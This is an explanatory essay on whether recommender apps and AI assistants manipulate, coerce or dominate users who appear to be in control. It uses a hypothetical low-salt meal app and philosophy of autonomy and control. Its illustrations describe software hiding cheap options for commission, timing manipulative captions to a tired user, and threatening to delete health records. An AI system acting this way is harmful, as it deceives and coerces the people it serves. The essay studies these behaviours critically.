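# Do autonomous devices manipulate or coerce their users while the users seem to be in control?

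## What it means for a device to steer its user

An autonomous device is a product or program that selects actions or recommendations towards a goal without step-by-step instruction from its user. The term covers learning thermostats, fitness trackers and self-driving cars, as well as software such as film recommenders, digital assistants and AI agents that run errands online. People usually choose these devices, set their goals and keep the right to refuse their output, so they seem to be in charge. Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, doubts that this is enough to put users in charge. He argues that the software that helps users reach their goals also regulates their behaviour, and that because third parties control the programming, the tool is partly theirs. The answer depends on what it means to steer somebody, and economists and philosophers had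 developed much of the vocabulary for that before such devices were common.

In a hypothetical case, Mara has high blood pressure and buys a health assistant app that works with a blood pressure cuff. She picks a low-salt diet plan from a list. Each evening the app shows her six dinners from about four thousand recipes that fit the plan. She taps one, the app draws up a grocery order, and nothing ships until she approves it. She can delete the app whenever she likes. But the software chooses the six dinners, their order and the words that describe them, using her past orders, her readings and the time of day. The company behind the app can change the software overnight and earns a commission on certain brands of ingredient.

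### Authority and effective control

User authority is the recognised power to choose a device, set its procedure and accept or reject its outputs. Mara has all of it. Authority differs from effective control, which a user has when the outcome depends on what she wants and would change if she wanted something else.

Suppose Mara would much prefer a bean soup at half the price of anything on her screen. The soup is in the catalogue and fits her plan, but no brand pays a commission on it, so the software ranks it nine-hundredth and she never sees it. She approves the best of the six dinners it shows her. The app would have shown the same six to a customer who did not care about price, so her wish for cheap food makes no difference to what she eats. She has little control over the result, even though she exercises her authority on every order.

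Economists know this gap from the study of firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a boss can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but she has reason to do so only when she has learned what the possible projects are worth. Her expected payoff is

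*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

Here *B* is what her own favourite project would bring her, *E* the probability that she informs herself, *e* the probability that the subordinate does, and *g*(*E*) the cost to her of finding out. The term *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests agree, so she can expect *αB* when the subordinate's favourite project goes through. The first part of the formula covers cases when she knows enough to choose for herself, and the second covers cases when she knows nothing and approves what she gets.

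Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Mara is in the boss's place and *α* is 0.6. She approves an order every evening, but she studies the catalogue and chooses for herself only one evening in ten. On the other nine she accepts the app's proposal, which is always ready. She then gets 0.1*B* + 0.9 × 0.6*B*, or 64% of what her own best choices would have brought, before counting the effort of study.

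Mara's approvals are reasonable. In the model, at least one project would seriously harm the boss, so an uninformed boss does better to accept the proposal than to pick blindly. Mara, too, would probably eat worse if she chose from four thousand recipes at random. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence either that a device has duped its user or that the user controls it.

The comparison with a firm needs two adjustments. First, a subordinate has private benefits to pursue, such as perks or a better career. An app has none, so the party whose interests may diverge from Mara's is the company. Second, for Aghion and Tirole the subordinate holds real authority whenever an uninformed boss follows his advice, even if their interests agree completely. On the definition of effective control used here, Mara could study nothing and still have control, provided that the app tracked her wishes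 and would still have done so had they been different. She would not have control if the app showed everybody the same six dinners and she happened to like them.

A person can also have control without authority. Mara's teenage son has no account and approves nothing, but if the app learns from what the family leaves on its plates, his tastes may shape the orders more than hers do.

### Raz's three conditions of autonomy

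One poorly chosen dinner does not take away a person's autonomy. To judge when a device does threaten it, Danaher uses the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) described the autonomous person as the "maker or author of his own life". Raz held that such a person must have enough rationality to form complex intentions and plan how to carry them out, have adequate options to choose from, and be independent, which for Raz means free from coercion and manipulation by others. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, classes these as conditions of the person, her context and her relation to other people, respectively. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's whole account is deeply relational, so the last condition may matter more than readers have tended to assume.

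Danaher prefers to treat the three conditions as matters of degree, but they can also be read as thresholds, so that anyone who meets all three is autonomous. On his view, the more rationality, options and independence people have, the more autonomous they are, up to a point of diminishing returns. Beyond that point, having more can be worse. For example, someone facing four thousand dinners in no particular order may fail to choose at all, though Danaher notes that studies of this "paradox of choice" disagree about how large the effect is.

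Independence allows similar trade-offs. Danaher wrote his chapter using a program that blocked distracting software, and he counts that as a gain in autonomy because his distractibility was interfering with what he most wanted to do. He therefore widens Raz's third condition to cover internal obstacles such as weakness of will, as well as domination by others. If Mara tells her assistant to refuse snack orders after ten at night, she gives up a little freedom at night to keep to what she wanted earlier in the day.

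Danaher therefore asks whether a given device undermines its user's rationality, range of options and independence. If it undermines all three, it clearly undermines autonomy. If it undermines only some of them, we have to judge how badly each condition suffers and how much that matters, and he offers no formula for doing so. This is a drawback of treating autonomy as a matter of degree, because two people could agree on every fact about Mara's app and still disagree about whether the time it saves her is worth the loss of independence.

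Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that the options condition should require an optimal set of options, not merely an adequate one, and that both standards demand more than people commonly suppose. Six decent low-salt dinners might be adequate, but on Wall's view one would also have to ask whether a better selection was possible, and the missing bean soup suggests that it was. Either standard is somewhat awkward to apply to dinner, since these philosophers are mostly interested in options that shape a life, such as careers.

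*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter from a book on algorithmic systems, separates local from global autonomy. An employee whose boss keeps assigning her projects she dislikes lacks local autonomy at work, even if she governs the rest of her life well. The chapter describes another woman who has local but not global autonomy, because her family and community fix nearly all her duties but give her wide latitude in carrying them out. So a device can wrong its user over a single order without damaging her life as a whole, and having many small choices does not prove that she set their limits.

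### Five kinds of influence

Each of the following acts by the assistant could end with Mara approving the same lentil stew.

- Persuasion offers someone reasons that she can think about and evaluate. The assistant displays the salt content of the stew beside that of the pie she usually orders.
- A nudge changes the choice architecture, meaning the arrangement of options, defaults and prompts, so that one option becomes likelier while the others stay available. The assistant puts the stew at the top of the list with its box already ticked, and the other five dinners sit just below.
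- Manipulation is influence that works other than by giving good reasons or making threats, though philosophers dispute whether it must also be hidden or intended. The assistant holds back the stew, in its most expensive branded version, until an hour when her records suggest that she is tired and discouraged, and then captions it as her last chance to save a failed week.
- Coercion gets someone to act by threatening to make her worse off than a baseline, the position against which a proposal counts as an offer or a threat. The assistant displays a notice that it will erase two years of her blood-pressure readings unless she approves the stew by midnight.
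- Domination is subjection to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. The assistant installs an update that lets the company replace her diet plan at will, without notice or appeal, and the company leaves the plan alone.

Persuasion and coercion are nearly moral opposites, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that both are usually open. People tend to know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. Raz distinguished coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which leaves the options in place but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). The midnight notice takes away Mara's option of declining the stew and keeping her records. The caption leaves her options intact,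 since every dinner is still on the menu afterwards.

Nudging is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Susser and colleagues do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels encourage people to slow down and reflect. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by placing healthy food at eye level, since the placement exploits a bias and is meant to influence them without their awareness. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good. The ticked box beside Mara's stew seems more like the cafeteria's food placement than a nutrition label, though a line explaining why the box was ticked would make it somewhat more like the label.

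Defenders of nudges reply that something has to come first on any list, so choosing the order deliberately cannot be manipulative in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a passenger in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into people, but is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The analogy defeats the general defence, because some influence being unavoidable does not excuse every deliberate use of it. It does not settle which rankings resemble the shove. A list sorted by salt content probably does not, while one sorted by commission and headed "chosen for you" comes much closer.

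Unlike the other forms of steering, domination needs no particular message or menu of options. O'Shea's *Disability and Domination* describes the republican view that the mere capacity for arbitrary interference threatens liberty and can breed fearful uncertainty and servility in those subject to it. Mara, for instance, might stop complaining to the company for fear that it would change her plan. Domination may be a concern even over something as small as dinner. Lazar's *Micro-domination* examines cases in which each dominated choice is inconsequential for a person's freedom but the whole series is consequential.

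### Four things a user can fail to notice

The complaint that devices steer people "without their noticing" covers four different kinds of ignorance. Mara may not notice that anything is influencing her choice. She may notice the influence but not know how it works, for example if she realises that the app ranks her dinners but not that the time of day affects the ranking. She may understand how it works but underestimate its strength, supposing that the top position sways her one evening in fifty when it actually sways her one in three. Or she may know all this but be wrong about whose interest the ranking serves, because she has never heard of the commissions.

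Susser and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they discuss privacy notices. Telling people that they are targets of manipulation does not neutralise it, they argue, because people would also need to know who is manipulating them, how and why. The list should also include the strength of the influence, because a user who thinks an influence trivial has little reason to guard against it, however well she understands the method. Susser and colleagues also explain why users might miss the influence altogether. Once people get used to a device, they stop noticing it and focus only on the task. This explanation comes from the philosophy of technology, not from measurement, and it bears mainly on the first kind of ignorance.

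Each kind is a gap between what a user believes and what is true, so evidence for it has to cover both the belief and the facts, which differ from one kind to the next. If the company shuffled the order of dinners at random for ten thousand customers and found that the top position raised a dish's sales by a third, it would have measured a strong influence but would not know whether customers had noticed it. If it then asked them, and most said that position played no part in their choice, that would be evidence that they missed the influence or underrated it, depending on how the question was worded. Their answers would still not show whether they knew about the commissions.

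A person can know one fact about an app's ranking without knowing the others. A survey might find that nine in ten customers know the app ranks their dinner options, yet all of them could be wrong about how. A journalist who uncovers the commission contracts shows whom the ranking is set up to benefit, but not whether it changes what anyone buys. A customer who reads the story may become suspicious of the company and still believe that her own choices are unaffected.

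The kinds of influence also differ in what a user can fail to notice. A threat cannot move Mara unless she notices it, so a coerced user at least knows that she is being pressured, even if she is wrong about who gains. She can be dominated without noticing anything, since the company may never use its power and there may be no event to notice.

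## The argument that users keep authority over their devices

Mara chose her health assistant, picked its diet plan and approves every order before it ships. Someone defending the app could argue that these powers already put her in charge.

1. The user chooses the device and can stop using it.
2. The user sets the device's goal and the procedure it follows.
3. Nothing the device proposes takes effect unless the user accepts it or, given the chance, declines to veto it.
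4. Whoever holds these powers over a process is in control of it.
5. So the user is in control of what the device does for her.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims different writers make for different purposes. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), supports the first premise when he says that no law or moral duty compels anyone to use an AI assistant, and that people have "residual control" over how far they rely on one. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds something close to the second, since she thinks that people determine the goals of the machines they own. For the third, Danaher says that users can veto a device's influence, and Ben Shneiderman, another computer scientist, wants people to be able to override their machines. The conclusion depends mostly on premise 4, because the earlier premises only list what the user is entitled to do. Danaher,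 at least, would qualify the conclusion, since he also thinks that devices can weaken their users' independence.

### Delegates and tools

People often hand over a task in order to control it better, so the fact that a person no longer performs a task given to a machine is not enough reason to doubt premise 4. In *The Control Paradox*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2020) points out that new technology is often meant to improve control, yet people fear that software and robots are taking control away from them. Di Nucci distinguishes controlling a task from having control of it, and delegating control from ceding or losing it.

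In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less user control. He gives the example of a thermostat, which runs the heating from minute to minute while the householder sets the temperature for the day and switches from heating to cooling in summer. Someone who got up all night to adjust the boiler by hand would do more of the controlling but would probably have a colder house. Shneiderman also notes that airlines divide control over at least four time frames. Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground staff decide on flight plans by the hour, and managers schedule maintenance by the week.

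The example of human assistants supports the same point. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) describe an incompetent personal assistant who books the wrong tickets and arranges the wrong visa, so that the boss has to check everything and ends up with more work than before. A good assistant removes these worries, and it would be odd to say that the boss lost control of her travel by hiring one. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, argues that whether it is wise or reckless to hand work to an AI agent depends on the task and the controls, as with any other delegation.

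These examples work partly because people can easily tell whether the delegate has done what they wanted. The householder can specify a temperature and feel whether the room is warm, and the thermostat's maker earns nothing extra if she sets it two degrees higher. But a dinner has many qualities that Mara never mentioned to the app, and the app's maker earns more from some dinners than from others. Keeping authority also does not always feel like being in control, as Di Nucci's own comparison with politics shows. Voters delegate power to representatives in order to be governed better, yet many feel disempowered even though they keep the authority to choose those representatives.

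Bryson would dispute that the app had taken charge. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she defines a robot as any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action, which includes a digital assistant that listens and talks. She argues that people own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence. If a tool does damage, the operator is ordinarily at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she did not mean that anyone may own a person. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, she said she regretted the title because nobody can separate the word from the history of human slavery.

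Bryson's view rules out the possibility that a machine with purposes of its own controls Mara's household, but it does less to show that Mara is in control. The "we" who determine a robot's goals are the people who design, manufacture, own and operate it, and in Mara's case these are different people with different interests. In one of Bryson's own examples, a train fails to make its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway decided what the station could do for the passengers, even though they operate the ticket machine themselves.

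Hernández-Ramírez (2019), in *Surveillance capitalism and the perils of augmented agency*, criticizes the comparison with servants more directly. He argues that smart devices let ordinary people feel waited on as the very rich are, but that this is a "false sense of augmented agency". A rich employer can replace a servant and clearly holds the power, whereas the owner of a houseful of voice-controlled devices has at best an illusion of power. His example is a voice-controlled toilet that would allow Amazon to compile and sell a schedule of the owner's bowel movements. The example is speculative, and it concerns what Amazon would learn; the toilet would still do what its owner asked. Losing privacy to a device's maker is a real loss, but it becomes a loss of control over the device only if someone uses the information to change what the device does or what its owner chooses.

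### Deferring, looking back and binding oneself

Mara seldom knows why the app offers her a particular stew. Danaher argues that this need not make her choice irrational. When an assistant gives several recommendations, the user can still reflect on the reasons for choosing among them. Even if it gives only one and the user follows it without understanding it, the user may know why they are deferring. Mara's reasons might be that the app has kept her within her salt limit for three months and that she has no time to read recipes. Danaher sees a serious problem only if deference becomes completely automatic, so that the user no longer decides to defer.

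It is hard to say how bad automatic deference to a device is, because people do so much automatically without one. Danaher calls this the paradox of internal automaticity. A practised driver no longer thinks through each movement, and someone may answer "I love you" by reflex, yet critics who object to handing tasks to software do not object to these habits. They could reply that a person has more control over her own habits than over software that a company runs. Danaher doubts that this will persuade everyone, since culture also instils many habits, such as automatic deference to social superiors. For the authority argument, whether Mara thinks about tonight's order may matter less than whether anything would make her start thinking about her orders again. Her habit still depends on her reasons if a week of bad dinners or high readings would send her back to the catalogue.

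People can also learn from how their choices turned out. Danaher relies on Stephanie Hare and Nicole Vincent, who accept that people may be bad at predicting what will make them happy but hold that nobody else can correct a person's judgement that something has made her happy. He concludes that this judgement is an authoritative guide, and that people should not be afraid to use it to veto a device or avoid the device altogether. He gives the example of his own bank, which sorts his spending into categories and suggests savings. He finds budgeting mind-numbing and had failed at it several times before, but he now saves more each month and does not miss the chore.

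This authority is narrower than the argument requires. Mara knows whether she enjoyed the stew, but not whether she would have enjoyed the bean soup more, because the app never showed it to her. She also cannot tell by introspection what her blood pressure would have been on another menu. Danaher claims this authority for users only about their happiness and fulfilment, and he can check his savings by looking at his bank balance instead.

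Software sometimes serves its user by stopping her from doing something. The program that blocked Danaher's distractions is a precommitment device, which lets a person restrict now what she will be able to do later, when she expects to be tempted. Danaher also mentions the Pavlok, a bracelet that gives its wearer an electric shock if she fails to keep certain commitments. He thinks the bracelet may not undermine her freedom, since she imposes it on herself.

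Precommitment helps the authority argument by showing how a device can frustrate a user's present wish and still act on her authority. But it does not fit premise 3 as it stands. Mara's ban on late snacks would do little for her if she could lift it with one tap at eleven at night, so a ban that works must take away her veto just when she wants to use it. The defender has to say that Mara holds the veto in the morning, when she set the rule and can still change it. That seems right for a ban that lasts one night, but less so for one that lasts a year, because she might change her mind for good reasons in the meantime. It is plainly wrong if the company can rewrite the terms while she is locked in.

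### Gal's four kinds of tool

How much authority a user has also depends on what she gets to decide. The legal scholar Michal Gal distinguished four kinds of algorithmic tool in a 2017 article that Danaher draws on. Mara's app could be any of these kinds, or combine several.

| Kind of tool | What the user decides | How it might work in Mara's app |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Exactly what the tool should achieve | She asks for bean soup, and the app finds the ingredients |
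| Menu of preferences | Which of the tool's options to take | She taps one of six dinners |
| Predicted preference | Whether to go along with a guess about what she wants | The app proposes the stew because customers with similar records liked it |
| Self-restraint preference | Which long-term interest should prevail over her wishes of the moment | The app refuses snack orders after ten |

A user of a stated-preference tool has the most authority, since she fixes the result and leaves only the means to the software. A user choosing from a menu still makes the final selection, but somebody else has decided what the options are. A user whose preference is predicted need not say anything, and she can only accept or reject the guess. Self-restraint tools vary more than the table shows, because the long-term interest may be either stated or predicted. Mara binds herself if she asks for the ban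 on snacks, but not if the software infers from other people's data that she would be better off with a ban and imposes it, however good the inference is.

Danaher considers stated-preference tools obviously good for autonomy and predicted-preference tools much less so. This seems correct as a ranking of how much authority users keep, but their effective control need not follow the same order. An app could obey Mara's request for bean soup by ordering the most expensive tins that fit the description. Another app might learn from her leftovers that she dislikes cumin, which she had never thought to mention, and so come closer to what she wants than it would by following her instructions.

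The legal scholar Karen Yeung sorts tools in another way that bears on premise 3. As Danaher reports, she asks whether a system is fixed or adaptive, whether it reacts to breaches of a standard or tries to pre-empt them, and whether it enforces the standard automatically, perhaps subject to a veto, or only recommends what to do. Each question has two answers, so there are eight kinds of system. Suppose Mara forgets to look at her phone one evening. If her app only recommends dinner, none arrives, but if it ships the stew at nine unless she cancels, she gets the stew. Premise 3 treats the two versions alike because she can stop the order in both, although her inattention benefits the company only in the second.

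### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons have produced a stricter standard than the one in premise 4. Campaigners and diplomats wanted humans to keep "meaningful human control" over machines that might kill, and researchers have since applied the phrase to cars, surgical robots and personal assistants. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes it as a way for people to control an autonomous system even when they are not operating it.

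In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account that Kuilman and colleagues adapt to AI assistants. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In their theory, a person guides an action if the action comes from a process that responds to reasons and she has taken, or can take, responsibility for that process. Applied to machines, the account has two conditions.

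- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- Tracing: someone can trace the system's conduct back to at least one person who understands the technology and its social significance, and whom others can therefore reasonably hold responsible.

The responsible person need not be in control when things go wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he chose to drink and then get into the car, so others can trace the crash to him. Pressing a button, however, is not enough. If a device did not respond to its user's reasons and nobody understood how it worked, both conditions would fail even if she approved everything it proposed.

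Mara's app responds fairly well to her need for less salt, since with a different plan she would see different dinners, but it does not respond to her wish for cheap food. She does not understand the ranking, but an engineer at the company may, in which case tracing leads to the company. Kuilman and colleagues accept this consequence, since their standard requires only that somebody be in control, not that the user be. They imagine an assistant that leaves certain plane tickets out of a traveller's options because other people's interests outweigh his wish to get there quickly. Such an assistant might be under meaningful human control even though the traveller does not control it.

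Meaningful human control is therefore stricter than premise 4 about how a system must behave, but less strict about who must control it. A device could pass the test and still fail to serve its user. But the test does rule out inferring that a user is responsible for a device just because she agreed to it, an inference that the authority argument makes tempting. Kuilman and colleagues point out that someone who has paid for a service and accepted its licence agreement may still lack the capacity to bear responsibility for what it does. The drunk driver knew what alcohol does to drivers, but when Mara installed the app, she had no comparable knowledge of what its ranking would do to her.

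One difficulty with the standard is deciding which of the user's reasons count. An assistant might act on Mara's current desires or on what she would want with more time and knowledge. Kuilman and colleagues see drawbacks to both. Current desires are easier to understand, but acting on them may trap her in poor routines. Acting on better-informed desires might lead to better results, but if Mara cannot follow the reasoning, she will not know when to intervene, and she may accept a mistake because she assumes the assistant knows best. Calvert, who supports the concept, concedes that it is not yet explicit enough to guide practical use.

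### The premises applied to Mara's app

Premise 1 is true of Mara, with one reservation. After one of the company's overnight changes, the program choosing her dinners may no longer be the one she installed. Her continued use is a new choice only if she knows about the change.

Premise 2 is half true. Mara set the goal when she picked the low-salt plan, but the company designed the procedure that selects her six dinners. In Shneiderman's example of satellite navigation, the user also sets the goal and the company designs the procedure, but the driver can ask for a shorter or more scenic route or tell the system to avoid certain roads. If Mara could tell her app to put cheap dinners first, premise 2 would be much closer to the truth.

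Premise 3 is true, but users can approve only what comes up for approval, and the bean soup never does. How carefully people read what they approve is a separate question for experiments.

Suppose the company tries out captions on Mara until it finds one that makes her approve the stew on almost any evening. Such a caption would fit Yeung's term "hypernudge", which means a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating from data about the user. Mara still chose the app, picked the plan and tapped the button, but she would have approved the stew even if she had come to the screen wanting soup. She has every power on the list and almost no effective control, so premise 4 is false as it stands. It holds only if the device does not itself shape the choices through which the user exercises her powers. This condition covers her other powers as well as her approval of dinners. A free trial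 timed for the week of her diagnosis might have led her to install the app, and the order in which the plans were listed might have led her to pick that one.

The defender can object that nobody's choices would pass this test. Danaher himself says that people's preferences and beliefs are never of their own making and that no choice architecture is neutral. If every influence destroyed control, Mara would not control what she bought in a village shop either. The objection is fair, so the condition should exclude only some kinds of shaping. A salt figure beside each dinner influences Mara, but it makes the outcome depend more closely on what she wants, because she wants less salt. The caption weakens that dependence. Premise 4 requires that her choices stay sensitive to her wishes despite the device's influence.

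Even this version leaves a difficult case. After a year of branded lentil stew, Mara may come to like it best. The app then gives her what she wants, and would give her something else if she wanted it, so she has effective control. But she came to want the stew because of the commission. People also acquire tastes from parents and school canteens, and few would call them victims of manipulation for that reason. Whether Mara's new taste is more worrying depends on how the app produced it. That is a question about her independence in Raz's sense, which the authority argument does not address.

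Even if the device shapes Mara's choices, the argument still proves that she has formal authority, which is worth having. When a journalist exposes the commissions, Mara can delete the app that evening without asking anyone. So long as she reads the order and loses nothing by declining it, her veto also keeps her from getting a dinner that she considers, when she taps, worse than no order. But this protection depends on her judgement at that moment, so it hardly protects her from a dinner that a caption has made her want.

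Danaher concludes that people should not think of themselves as helpless, and should consider who made an assistant, and why, before they rely on it. He would avoid an assistant if there are few options to sort through and its maker's motives are abhorrent, but sees little to fear if there are too many options to manage and the motives are acceptable. Mara's case is somewhere in between, because she has four thousand recipes to choose from and the company behind her assistant takes commissions. Danaher says that users in this position must weigh the risks for themselves, which Mara could not do until she found out about the commissions.

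## Danaher's case that algorithmic tools weaken users' independence

The authority argument holds only if a device does not shape the choices through which its user exercises her powers. Danaher thinks many devices do shape these choices, but he has given different answers about how new and how serious this is.

Danaher started with the use of algorithms in government. In *Rule by Algorithm, Big Data and the Threat of Algocracy* (2014), he responded to the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who had argued that data-mining by states and companies threatened democracy. "Algocracy" is Danaher's word for governance by software that mines data to constrain or control what people do. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he asked whether public decisions remain legitimate when officials rely on algorithms. He worried that citizens cannot understand such systems well enough to challenge them or take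 part in their decisions. He considered both resisting and accommodating the systems, but expected neither to succeed without risking other things people value.

Mara chose her app, but a taxpayer cannot refuse to use the tax office's software. In a 2017 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher suggested that private systems raise the same concerns even when people formally consent to them. He therefore had to explain how a tool could weaken the independence of someone who freely adopted it.

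### The lotus and the barbed wire

In his 2018 paper on AI assistants, Danaher discusses two critics who think that such tools weaken users' independence. The complexity scientist David Krakauer separates tools that complement a mental ability from tools that compete with it. Skilled users of an abacus can still do sums when someone takes it away, because they have built a model of it in their heads. People who rely on a calculator are no better at arithmetic without it. Krakauer thinks AI assistants compete with mental abilities, as calculators do. He compares recommender systems to the lotus in the *Odyssey*, which was so delicious that the sailors who ate it no longer cared about going home.

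Morozov argues that data-driven systems confine people behind "invisible barbed wire". In his view, people do not notice that they are confined to a pleasant space they did not choose, because they believe they can go anywhere. He imagines a phone that alerts its owner whenever she is about to do something unhealthy, so that she no longer needs to know why it would be unhealthy.

Krakauer's fear would come true for Mara if she lost the ability or the will to plan a low-salt week herself, whereas Morozov's would come true if she remained a capable cook but had no idea there was a bean soup. Danaher assesses both fears by asking how assistants affect each of Raz's three conditions of autonomy.

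### Rationality mostly survives

Danaher spends little time on rationality in his 2019 chapter. He argues that an assistant is useful only to someone who already has goals and can plan, and that it gives her information and means for carrying out her plans. He thinks it unlikely that such tools could destroy the capacity to form complex intentions.

The best evidence against him concerns skills. The writer Nicholas Carr draws on an experiment in which Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues gave people a version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, where a party has to cross a river without the cannibals eating the missionaries. One group used bare software, and the other had on-screen prompts that included the permissible moves. Danaher reports that the prompts made people quicker at first, but those who worked without them ended up solving the puzzle more efficiently and with fewer wrong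 moves. Eight months later, they also remembered better how to solve it.

Danaher accepts that people probably lose skills they hand over, but he replies that Carr needs to show either that the loss spreads to other kinds of thinking or that the lost skill was especially valuable. Carr argues that it does spread, because the internet has already made people too distractible for serious thought. Danaher answers with research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who found that people short of money or time reason worse about other things because the shortage absorbs their attention. An assistant that took over some of their chores might help them think better.

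The puzzle experiment supports Krakauer's comparison with the calculator, at least for one task, but it does not show that anyone became less able to set and pursue goals. Losing a skill could still affect a person's independence. If Mara forgets how to plan a week's meals, studying the catalogue will take her longer, so she will do it less often and accept more of what the company proposes. Danaher similarly says that people who lose practice at sorting options may become easier to manipulate.

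### Filtering can widen or narrow the options

Recommender systems seem to threaten the options condition directly, because they work by leaving options out. Danaher mentions the lists that Amazon and Netflix show him, and says that Google Maps sometimes highlights one route so strongly that it is in effect the only choice. A tool that acts by default goes further, because it chooses unless the user intervenes. In each case, the selection may suit the company better than the user.

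But a filter can also relieve the paradox of choice, because someone who could never search ten million films can choose among twenty. In the 2018 paper, Danaher adds that filtering could align a person's lower-order preferences with their higher-order ones, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, if Mara craves crisps but wishes she did not, an app that hides them helps her act on that wish.

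Whether it does so depends on what the software learns from. If it learns from her diet plan, it will hide the crisps, but if it learns from what she taps late at night, it may put them first. Six dinners picked for low salt and low price might serve her better than sixty picked for commission, so the number of dinners on the screen is a poor guide to whether she has adequate options.

### Tools that belong to two parties

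Danaher thinks the real problem is independence. Even an ordinary hammer influences its owner a little, because having one in the workshop makes driving nails easier and so more attractive. But a "smart" hammer, unlike an ordinary one, might be programmed to set a daily target of nails and scold its owner for missing it. Another party would write and revise that program, so the tool would be "theirs as well" as the owner's.

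Companies keep monitoring and updating such tools after people start using them, and often pass the data on to others. Users grow comfortable with the tool and come to trust it, and a company can abuse that trust. Danaher recognises that companies could also use tools to coerce people openly, for instance through insurance premiums. But he considers subtle interference more important, and his main example of it is the hypernudge.

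Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, builds the idea from a standard account of control systems, in which any system needs a way of gathering information, a standard or target, and a way of changing behaviour to meet it. An ordinary nudge sets the target and the way of changing behaviour only once, while a hypernudge runs all three parts as a loop. In Mara's app, the loop might go as follows.

1. The software records what she orders, what she scrolls past, her blood-pressure readings and the time of day.
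2. It compares her record with those of other customers, and predicts which dishes she is likely to approve and under what presentation.
3. It changes her choice architecture to fit the prediction, for example by moving the stew to the top and rewriting its caption.
4. She approves the stew, picks something else or closes the app.
5. The software adds her response to the data, revises its prediction and rearranges tomorrow's screen.

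Yeung points out that the updating runs in three directions. The user's screen changes in response to her behaviour and surroundings. Data also flows back to the company, which can reuse it for other purposes. And the company can adjust each person's screen in response to trends across the whole population, so Mara's dinners may change because of what ten thousand strangers did last week.

She compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither compels a driver, since he can take the hump fast if he accepts the jolt, and he can ignore a suggested turn. But the hump slows ambulances as much as other vehicles, and it doesn't adjust when a driver ignores it. If he ignores Google Maps, the software works out a new route from his new position and the current traffic. The hump also affects only a vehicle or two at a time, while one change to Facebook's software can affect millions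 of people.

The navigation example shows that a hypernudge need not work against the user, since constant updating helps the driver get where he wants to go. Yeung fears the use of the same technique to serve a company's interests, and her definition doesn't specify whose interests a hypernudge serves.

Yeung classifies algorithmic regulation by asking three either-or questions, one about each part of a control system. Mara's app could be set up either way for each question.

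| Part of the system | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed: her salt limit stays the same all year | Adaptive: the limit moves with her readings |
| Monitoring | Reactive: the app responds after she orders a salty pie | Pre-emptive: the app predicts the evening when she will want one and acts first |
| Changing behaviour | Automatic: the app replaces the pie, perhaps subject to her veto | Recommending: the app suggests a replacement |

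Danaher says that, intuitively, a system that pre-empts people and enforces its standards automatically threatens autonomy more than one that reacts and recommends. A hypernudge is an awkward case for the authority argument because it mixes the two. It adapts and predicts but leaves the decision to the user. The more accurately the software predicts which suggestions Mara will accept, the less difference there is between recommending a dinner and sending it. She can still refuse the stew, but the software has learned to suggest it on evenings when she won't.

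### The reply that nothing has changed

Danaher takes seriously the objection that this threat to independence is "an old wolf in new clothing". People have always pushed one another into beliefs and allegiances, and nobody chooses the culture they are born into. Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom have warned against judging a new technology by its risks while ignoring the faults of what it would replace. A tool that steers its users may still leave them freer if it replaces something that steered them more or releases them from habits they inherited.

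Suppose that before Mara had the app, she shopped at a supermarket that sold its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder. Even if commissions now influence what she eats, the fees that brands paid for shelf space influenced it before. A critic who compares the app with a free choice among every recipe in the world is using a baseline that Mara never had.

This objection is effective against the claim that devices have ended an age of independent choice. It is less effective against the claim that they weaken independence, because the supermarket may have been weakening it too. It also doesn't rule out that the app steers Mara more effectively than the shelf did. Danaher therefore considers three possible differences in effect, since a new method that produced the old result would give no new cause for concern.

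#### Speed and scale

People can often resist interference that happens at a human pace because they have time to spot it and respond before it changes form. Danaher argues that software changes too fast for this, so it overwhelms people's natural forms of resistance.

Danaher offers no measurements, but a made-up example shows how his argument could work. Suppose Mara needs ten evenings to see through a trick, such as the most expensive dish always coming first. If the company redesigns the screen once a year, each trick works on her for ten evenings out of 365, or less than 3% of the time. If the only difference is that the software switches to a new trick every week, she never catches up, and some trick is working on her every evening.

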